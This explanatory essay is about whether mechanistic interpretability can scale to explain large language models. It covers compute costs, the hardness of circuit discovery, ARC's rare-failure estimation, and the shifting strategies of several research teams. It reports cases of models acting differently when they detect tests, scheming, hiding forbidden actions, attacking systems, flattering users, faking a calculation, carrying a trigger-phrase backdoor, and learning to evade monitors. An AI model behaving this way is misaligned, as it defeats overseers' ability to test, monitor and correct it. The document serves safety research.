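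The transcoder that Draye and colleagues trained for Llama 3.2 1B has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, and each direction is a list of 2,048 numbers. Its 136 tables therefore contain about 18 billion weights, and the encoders add another 2 billion, so the transcoder is roughly 16 times as large as the model it helps to explain. With the same number of features per layer, a model with 100 layers and a residual stream of 10,000 entries would need about 3.3 trillion weights in these tables alone.

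Training also takes much more compute as models grow. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 chip-hours for Gemma 2 9B, 18 times their estimate for the 2B model. The larger run has 2.5 times as many features and three times as many training tokens, which together account for a factor of 7.5. The rest comes from the larger model's extra layers and wider residual stream.

Anthropic has not published how much compute it used to train its largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the run used 30 million features and about 16 billion tokens. The product of those two numbers is 32 times the product assumed for Gemma 2 9B. If Haiku had the same number of layers and the same width as Gemma, the run would have taken about 120,000 chip-hours, or 14 years on a single H100.

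Storage grows with the number of tokens. Draye and colleagues needed about 20 terabytes for 300 million tokens, before compression. At the same rate, 16 billion tokens would take more than 1,000 terabytes, even for a model as small as theirs.

A company that trains leading models can afford this much computation. Ameisen and colleagues also estimate that computing only with active features could reduce it by a factor of up to half the number of layers.

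The size of the graphs is a harder problem, because somebody has to make sense of them. If a features are active per layer at each token, the number of possible edges between features in a prompt of T tokens is

a² × L(L − 1)/2 × T(T + 1)/2

The three factors count pairs of features, layers and positions. Each pair of positions counts in only one direction, because information cannot flow from a later token to an earlier one. The table uses a = 10 and L = 24, which gives 240 active features per token, close to the figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The last column assumes pruning keeps one edge in 500, as it typically does on short prompts.

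| Tokens in the prompt | Possible edges | Edges after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 million | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 14 billion | 28 million |
| 100,000 | 138 trillion | 276 billion |

Computing a full graph also takes one backward pass for every active feature, or 240,000 passes for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can start from the answer and expand only the nodes that influence it most, stopping at a chosen number of nodes. This keeps the graph small enough to compute and read, but it leaves out more of the computation as prompts get longer.

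### Behaviour that lasts for hours

Most published circuit studies use prompts of a sentence or two, but current models read long documents, write thousands of tokens of reasoning, use tools and work on a task for hours. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. It added that sampling, multi-turn conversations and tool calls make the algorithms to be explained considerably more complex.

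An attribution graph explains the score of a possible next token. Sampling then picks one token at random, according to the model's probabilities, and that token becomes input for the next step. A chain of reasoning with 10,000 tokens therefore needs 10,000 graphs, and no graph can explain the random draws between them. If each of 1,000 steps had a 0.1% chance of producing a token that sends the reasoning in another direction, only 37% of runs would stay on the original course (0.999 to the power of 1,000), and a complete explanation of one such run might not apply to the other 63%.

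When a model uses tools, part of the computation happens outside the network. An agent may act on a program's output or a note it saved earlier, so the reason for its action lies partly in that output or note. The agent's written reasoning can help researchers follow what happened, but it can also be inaccurate. In the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the model made up a cosine value while claiming to have calculated it.

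Turn-averaged dictionaries reduce the work by describing a whole reply at once instead of token by token. But a long agent session may still contain hundreds of turns, and researchers would have to explain how the content of one turn led to an action many turns later.

Open-ended behaviour also makes labels harder to check. For sums of two numbers below 100, Ameisen and colleagues could test every feature on every possible input, which exposed mistakes in labels they had written from example texts alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature as being for results that end in 5, when it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They suggest that such errors are probably worse for dozens of slightly different refusal features, because nobody can list all the inputs.

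### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

Faster chips and better agents would help with all of this work, but extra computing power does little to change the limit that Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They asked how the time needed to find a circuit grows with network size, and proved their results for networks made only of MLP layers.

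One interpretability task is to find the smallest set of neurons that still gives the network's answer on one input when all the other neurons are off. Checking a proposed set takes only one run, but a network with 50 neurons has 2⁵⁰ possible sets, about a million billion, and each extra neuron doubles the number. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many such problems are NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case of one quickly, without trying every set, would also lead to fast solutions for thousands of well-known problems that have no known fast algorithm. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Many of the problems stay hard even if an approximate answer is good enough.

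Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is harder still. Fifty inputs that can each be on or off have about a million billion combinations, and a proposed circuit must work on every one. Even checking a single circuit may therefore be infeasible, and searching for the smallest one requires many such checks.

More modest goals are feasible, such as finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which works on a given input but fails if one particular neuron is removed. If we switch on the neurons one by one in any fixed order, some neuron must turn failure into success, because the empty network fails and the full network works. Binary search finds such a neuron among a million in about 20 runs. The neurons switched on up to that point form the circuit, which may still contain hundreds of thousands of neurons it does not need.

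Practical methods such as ACDC and attribution patching are fast, and the circuits they find often work, but they cannot rule out a much smaller or quite different circuit. Consistent with this, researchers have found many alternative circuits in GPT-2.

These are worst-case results that cover every possible network, so they do not show how hard the problems are for trained ones. Finding the best delivery route is NP-hard, for example, but companies plan good routes every day. Hardness proofs typically rely on networks specially constructed to encode logical puzzles, and ordinary training may never produce anything like them.

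Newer work gives the reply some support. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) present an efficient way to estimate a subgraph of a chosen size that approximates a language model's full output. They found that computation in a variety of models falls into two distinct phases, and that a small subgraph, mostly in the early layers, can reconstruct part of the result. Trained models evidently have structure that a fast method can exploit. But an approximate circuit for one input is among the easier circuits to find, and the method's success does not extend to finding the smallest circuit or one that holds on every input.

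### Why explained prompts do not add up

Suppose researchers explain a model's behavior on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and find nothing dangerous. If the model misbehaves on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that the sample contains no misbehavior is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.0003. The researchers can be 95% confident only that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 3 prompts in 10,000. Over 100 million prompts, that would allow up to about 30,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that future prompts will resemble the sample, which is false if someone is looking for a jailbreak.

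An explanation should be more useful than a test, because it describes a mechanism that may apply to other prompts. In the line-breaking study, for example, the researchers used the mechanism to predict an error they had not seen. But Ameisen and colleagues call their attribution graphs only "locally valid". The graphs take one prompt's attention patterns as given and omit inactive features. If a model had a hidden instruction to insert a flaw into code whenever a certain phrase appeared, the features that detect the phrase would be inactive on every prompt without it, so thousands of correct graphs could all fail to show the danger.

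Merging the explanations that researchers already have is also difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. The features also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. Researchers need larger dictionaries to find rare concepts, but those dictionaries split common behaviour into more special cases, which makes a general rule harder to see.

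### Estimating rare failures from the weights

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, want to calculate how often a model will fail without first producing an explanation that people can read. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the aim as estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour from the algorithm a model has learned, even if nobody has seen an example of that behaviour. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate.

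ARC calls such an estimate "mechanistic", though Winer admits that the word has no exact definition. The working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. This applies to every part of the model as well as the whole, so a researcher may not conclude that two neurons are correlated in general just because they were correlated on 100 samples. Showing that each neuron is harmless is also not enough, because harmful behaviour can arise from interactions between neurons. Many of ARC's methods therefore break an estimate into simple terms that researchers have reason to treat as uncorrelated.

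For example, a single neuron might compute ReLU(3x + 4y), where x and y are independent random numbers from the standard bell curve. The weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so we can calculate the average output without running the neuron. It is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating the average by running the neuron on 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.03.

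The advantage is larger for rare events. The same bell curve shows directly that the sum exceeds 25 about once in 3.5 million inputs. Someone who tried 10,000 inputs would almost certainly not see this happen and might conclude that it never does.

In deeper layers, the sums no longer follow exact bell curves, because the neurons before them have distorted the distribution. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that starts from the bell-curve approximation and keeps track of the most important deviations from it as it moves through the layers. For a network with n neurons per layer and a target error of ε, the running times grow as follows:

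sampling: n²/ε²

mechanistic estimate: n/ε²

For any fixed depth, the algorithm therefore beats sampling once the network is wide enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With about as much arithmetic as N samples would need, it could sometimes estimate probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

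ARC hopes to extend this to every kind of network. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any architecture and any compute limit, some mechanistic method is at least as accurate as random sampling. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Under that definition, understanding a network means being able to predict its behaviour from its structure with no more compute than it would take to run the network and observe the behaviour, whether or not a person can follow the calculation.

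The main obstacle is training. The successful algorithm works on networks with random weights, where the deviations from a bell curve are small and regular. Training can make a few particular deviations important, and the algorithm would have no way to identify which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes watching the network during training and recording new structure as it appears, as "advice" for the estimator. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for a language model. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports progress on trained networks, but only those with two layers.

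Even a good estimator would need mathematical descriptions of the inputs a model will receive and of what counts as a catastrophe, and Winer lists both as missing. It would also produce an estimate, which is less certain than a proof. The present gap is clearest in the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of models that researchers have yet to interpret even though each has fewer than 1,500 weights.

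## How long might full understanding take, and who still aims for it?

Nobody can calculate how long it would take to explain a model with hundreds of billions of weights, since even some tiny models remain unexplained. The published estimates are personal judgments, and most come from people whose employers have a stake in the answer. They also concern different things. Amodei predicted when researchers will be able to diagnose a model's problems, Hilton judged how much researchers understand now, and Nanda asked whether interpretability can be reliable enough to depend on.

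Two leading teams announced that full understanding was no longer their main focus: Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Anthropic in December 2026.

### Amodei's bet on diagnosis

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the clearest dates. In April 2025 he wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, an "MRI for AI", within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He also set Anthropic the goal of making interpretability able to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

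Both dates concern diagnosis, which is less than full understanding and could succeed while most of a model's mechanisms remained unexplained. The scan Amodei describes would probably find a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, or a weakness that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again. They might detect a tendency to deceive without being able to explain how the model adds numbers or writes verse, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a brain scan without knowing how the brain produces speech.

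His main reason was the pace of recent work. By April 2025, researchers had some ability to identify millions of concepts in a model and to trace the steps behind an answer, neither of which they could do a year earlier. He also described an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

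This is weak evidence for a date. One good year doesn't establish a trend, and the teams in the exercise knew there was something to find. Amodei himself noted that researchers had found only a few circuits, by hand, out of the millions he expected a model to contain.

He was also worried that 5 to 10 years would be too slow. He thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wanted more researchers to join the field and governments to restrict exports of AI chips to China. If democracies had a lead of even one or two years, he argued, they could use part of it to get the scan working before they built the most powerful systems. The essay is a call to action as well as a forecast, and his company hoped to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability.

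### Where the 2027 goal stands

Anthropic had not reached the goal by early December 2026. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026) summarises the interpretability team's new plans in Chinese. It reports that the company considers its current white-box methods, which read a model's activations directly, too unreliable to be a main line of defence. They already serve as a second check, because they can catch problems missed by black-box methods, which use only what a model writes and does.

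That verdict is about monitoring models, whereas developers would use Amodei's scan as a check-up between rounds of training. They would have more time and could run more experiments during a check-up, so it could become reliable before monitoring does. But both depend on recognising a problem from a model's internals. "By 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, so Anthropic has either a few weeks or about a year left.

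It may be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met its goal of detecting most of a model's problems, because nobody has a complete list of them. Suppose developers know of 40 problems from tests and user complaints, and their tools detect 36 of them, or 90%. If the model has another 60 problems that neither the tools nor anyone else has noticed, the true figure is 36%. Researchers can plant flaws on purpose so that they know the total, but this only measures detection of the kinds of flaw they thought to plant.

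Tom McGrath of Goodfire raised the same difficulty about the Jacobian lens. He warned that a model may contain something the tool doesn't show, and that an auditor wants a stronger guarantee, according to ZURB's *You can see inside the model now you still can't trust it*.

### Nanda's case against relying on it

In May 2025, a month after Amodei's essay, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability would probably not become a highly reliable way to find deception in superintelligent AI. He was writing in a personal capacity and criticising a view he had once held, that researchers have to look inside a deceptive AI because its internal processing would be much harder to fake than its outputs.

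Nanda agreed that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but he objected that people held them to a stricter standard than interpretability, whose problems look no easier to solve. Superposition and the errors in the best tools would prevent confident conclusions even if a model was not deceptive. More generally, he doubted that anyone can be very sure of a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations.

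He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough idea of what "highly reliable" might mean. An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose one monitor reads a model's written reasoning and catches 90% of dangerous actions, and another reads its activations and catches 60%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share that gets past both is

0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 4%

To bring the failure rate down to 0.1%, the second monitor would have to catch 99% of what the first one misses. Cutting it from 10% to 4% is still a large improvement, and Nanda concluded that interpretability belongs in a collection of imperfect safeguards because it can fail in different cases from the others. The benefit shrinks if both monitors miss the same cases. If the second catches only 20% of what the first misses, the failure rate falls only to 8%.

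Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a scan could detect most problems and still fall far short of 99.9%. Whether partial understanding is enough depends on what it is used for. A developer looking for faults to fix can accept misses that would be intolerable if the scan were the only safeguard against a disaster.

Nanda gave no date. He was pessimistic about the path that human researchers were following, but made an exception for research by AI systems. He felt unable to predict what a huge number of automated researchers might discover, and thought they could plausibly exist before superintelligence does. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarised him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

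### Under 1%, or 90%?

In October 2026, two well-informed people seemed to give very different accounts of how much researchers understand. Hilton estimated that they understand well under 1% of what goes on inside leading models, whereas Cammarata reported that about 90% of the neuron poles in an open model have one main function.

Both could be right, because they count different things. Suppose a model has a million neurons, 900,000 of them accurately labeled, and each neuron affects 1,000 others. That makes a billion connections. If researchers can say what a million of those connections are for, they have labeled 90% of the neurons but explained 0.1% of the connections. The field has no agreed unit for measuring understanding, so a single percentage such as Hilton's can only be a judgment. It is still informative, because it comes from someone who works on predicting what networks will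 do.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the anonymous author testingthewaters (2026), proposes a more practical standard for Goodfire's findings about neurons. An explanation should tell us more about what a model will do than the prompt does, in situations the researchers have not studied. It suggests testing explanations on gibberish, jailbreaks and made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron's label may be accurate on ordinary web pages but fail on all three.

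Cammarata is hopeful because readable neurons would change how researchers work. Researchers could watch data flow through a network's own neurons and circuits, and have AI agents run many experiments to test their explanations. Cammarata reports similar findings in models with up to trillions of weights. If these findings hold, size alone does not make neurons unreadable.

The essay also gives a rare example of how long understanding has taken. Cammarata describes an improved version of InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network that feels mostly understood, about seven years after Cammarata and Olah found InceptionV1's car circuit in 2019. The next network may not take as long, because the field spent much of that time using other methods on other models, and agents can now do work that people once did by hand. But InceptionV1 only classifies images and does not write, plan or use tools,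 and Cammarata's view that the improved version is mostly understood is a personal judgment.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced on 1 December 2025 that over the previous year it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses problems it thinks matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) turn out well, then measures progress on tasks with a clear result.

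The team's leading example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misbehaviour at all in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers ran the model on two contrasting prompts, one that suggested a test and one that suggested a real user, and subtracted the activations:

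v = h(test) − h(real user)

They then subtracted this direction from the model's activations during the alignment tests, which made the model less likely to treat them as tests. It then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

A direction from a single pair of prompts worked, although nobody had traced how Claude recognises a test. Dictionaries of features, which had taken years to develop, worked no better. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem. The 8% figure may be too low, because the model could still have recognised some tests, or too high, because changing activations can itself cause misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

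The team changed its approach for two reasons. Models had become more interesting to study because they now recognise tests, exploit flaws in their training and sometimes seem to scheme, which researchers could previously discuss only in theory. The team was also disappointed with the results of ambitious work, including its own. It had spent the first half of 2024 making dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, and felt afterwards that it had learned little. It did not know how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. The team learned more from comparing dictionaries with simpler tools on practical tasks, even though the dictionaries often performed worse.

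The team therefore recommends starting from a distant aim, which it calls a North Star, and finding a proxy task that researchers can attempt today. For example, the aim might be to stop future models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The team advises trying the simplest methods first and inventing new ones only if those fail. It also lets researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time (it aims for two weeks) before they look for a task that tests whether they have found anything.

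Success on a proxy task can be misleading. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a badly designed test and still miss every lie told without that phrase. The team's answer is to keep checking whether success on the task would still be evidence of progress towards the aim.

The team wants the projects it chooses to pay off within about ten years. This criterion is not a forecast of when full understanding will arrive. The team thinks AGI could be only two to five years away and particularly values research that would be useful by then. But it would prefer quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years off, because it believes long-term progress usually comes in short steps. It still regards ambitious reverse engineering as "one bet among several" and does not ask others to stop, but it does ask them to judge that work by what it achieves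 on tasks.

One researcher who commented on Google DeepMind's announcement thought this way of choosing projects would steer people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both views are plausible about science in general, but the two-week limit makes the first more convincing here. A theory that takes years to predict anything useful would be unlikely to survive such a check unless somebody protected it.

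### Why Anthropic followed

Anthropic had been the best-known organisation pursuing the ambitious programme. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, May 2023) described the team's work as laying a foundation, mainly by trying to resolve superposition, and left the problem of scale for later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

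Google DeepMind's team emphasized disappointing progress and weak feedback. Lindsey puts more weight on what current models do and on the help safety researchers need with them.

One reason is that it may be getting harder to supervise models by reading what they write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, developers need methods that inspect activations.

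Another is that models have done things that need investigating. Lindsey mentions attacks on real people and computer systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. To respond properly, a developer has to know what the model represented about its situation when it acted and which parts of the context influenced it. A year earlier, Nanda had described a hypothetical case in which a model puts a security hole into important monitoring code. The model might be malicious or merely confused, and nobody would know how to react without a rigorous account of the cause. By December 2026, investigating such behavior had become a regular part of the Anthropic team's work.

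The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour, and it continues basic research on how models think and generalise. It studies these at several levels of abstraction and no longer assumes that every useful explanation must start with the smallest parts. According to Sina, the researchers trace unwanted behaviour by changing the context, sampling new responses and analysing activations, and AI agents have made some early progress in locating the components involved.

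The new priorities are arguably closer to Amodei's 2027 goal than the old ones were. Researchers trying to detect and explain a model's faults can start with those faults, whereas a complete decomposition would also have had to account for unrelated knowledge, such as French grammar.

The field is small enough that when two well-funded teams change direction, the effort towards full understanding shrinks noticeably. Wiblin puts the field at hundreds of people, up from a handful five years before. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that between 30 and 60 full-time researchers were working on pragmatic interpretability.

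### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on models with very few weights, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 opinion piece. Gao concedes that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies a large bet.

Gao expects two main gains. The first is better diagnosis when a model's behaviour fits more than one explanation, for instance when the model may be scheming. A programmer who looks for a bug by printing a few values at a time may form a misleading picture of the program. A debugger shows the program's whole state, so it can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao hopes that understanding a model's mechanisms will help its developers in the same way.

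The second gain is knowledge that stays useful when models change. A developer who fixes a model's behavior by trial and error does not know when the fix will stop working, but one who knows why it works may at least get a warning. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break eventually. Google DeepMind's team could reply that simple methods are easy to replace, but this is true only if somebody notices that they have broken.

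Gao also rejects the complaint that ambitious work lacks feedback. One demanding test is causal scrubbing. Suppose researchers claim that an attention head contributes only one thing to an answer, the fact that the subject is singular. They can replace the head's output with its output on a different sentence that also has a singular subject. If the claim is correct and complete, the model should do just as well. If it does worse, the head was contributing something that the explanation left out. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind that Gao and colleagues can devise, so researchers use weaker tests. Gao sees this as room for measurable progress, although the zero scores also show how far away the goal is. Gao adds that researchers have little incentive to adopt stricter tests, because the new results would look no more impressive than older ones.

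As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits for tasks of roughly similar difficulty. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 chooses between "Mary" and "John" using more than two dozen attention heads. At 64 channels per head, that is more than 1,500 channels, and the explanation left out the MLP layers. OpenAI's newer circuits need about six channels and neurons. But the newer circuits come from models that the team trained to be readable, so the comparison makes the method look better than it is, as Gao partly acknowledges.

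Gao estimates that a person can often understand one of these circuits fully in a day. If a large model contained a million such circuits, understanding each of them would take one person 4,000 years at 250 working days a year, but 10,000 agents working at the same speed would need only 100 days. This rough calculation leaves out interactions between circuits and assumes that ordinary models contain circuits this simple, but it explains why so much of the hope for full understanding depends on automation.

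The next target would be a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Gao expects its recurring patterns to help researchers build an interpretable equivalent of GPT-2, and then of larger models. Sparse models could then be useful despite their inefficiency. Some supporters would start with even smaller models. One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposed fully explaining a one-layer model, then models with two and four layers.

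Another reader doubted that the goal makes sense, arguing, like Lillicrap and Kording, that AI systems absorb too much of the world's detail for any person to hold in mind. A more modest goal is for a person to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The reader asked how this goal differs from the pragmatic approach if good but uncertain answers are enough. Still, the reader wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, because they seem especially likely to produce new tools and to apply to very different future systems.

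Supporters answer that the two approaches differ once developers act on what they find. Training a model until an alarm stops sounding may teach it to avoid setting off the alarm rather than to stop the behaviour. A deeper explanation might let developers correct the cause, and might be harder for a model to evade. One commenter who takes this view would call a research programme promising if it "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort", perhaps with a lot of AI labour. By that standard, disappointing results after two or three years are not a reason to stop.

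Goodfire, an interpretability company, hopes to understand how training changes a model as well as to inspect the result. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives the example of an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's tests had not revealed the problem before release, and it became known only through users' complaints. The company's *Intentional Design* proposes using interpretability to steer training, so that developers can choose more deliberately what a model learns.

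The worry about alarms also applies to that plan. The more directly a signal from inside the model guides training, the greater the risk that the model learns to satisfy the signal. Goodfire needs explanations that stay accurate under this pressure, which is a stronger requirement than being accurate when researchers only observe the model.

The company also expects scientific benefits. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, its chief executive Eric Ho discusses work on a DNA model from the Arc Institute. Such a model may have learned biology that people don't yet know, and interpretability could extract it. Partial understanding is enough here, because a single confirmed discovery has value even if the rest of the model isn't understood.

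### Will the methods catch up with the models?

How long full understanding takes depends heavily on how much AI speeds up the research and how quickly the task itself grows. The following figures are invented. Suppose that explaining today's leading model would take 200 years at the current pace, and that AI then doubles the pace of research every year. After T years, researchers will have done

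(2ᵀ − 1) / ln 2

years' worth of work at the original pace. They reach 200 when T is about 7. If each year's leading model also takes more work to explain than the last, the answer changes completely:

| Pace of research | Size of the task | Time until researchers finish |
|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | 200 years |
| doubles every year | constant | about 7 years |
| doubles every year | grows by half every year | about 17 years |
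| doubles every year | doubles every year | never, because the share explained levels off at about 0.7% |

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that everything researchers learn about one model applies to the next, and that nobody has to check the explanations agents produce.

Two people could therefore agree on all the present evidence while one expects full understanding in 7 years and the other expects it never to come. This makes both Nanda's uncertainty about automated researchers and Cammarata's interest in experiments by agents reasonable. Neither has shown how fast the work will go. AI progress would speed up the research, but it also produces models that are harder to understand, as Amodei recognised when he called the situation a race.

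Models can become harder to explain when the way they work changes, as well as when they grow. Claude Mythos 5.2 leaves more of its reasoning unwritten than its predecessors did. testingthewaters points out that outsiders do not know whether Goodfire's findings about neurons in open models apply to the leading companies' unpublished designs. The same writer expects less of the work to transfer if models move to a fully recurrent design, which would process text by repeatedly updating an internal state. Gao sees the possibility of such changes as a reason to look for principles that would still hold after them. Google DeepMind's team generally prefers to wait until the new behaviour appears in a model it can test.
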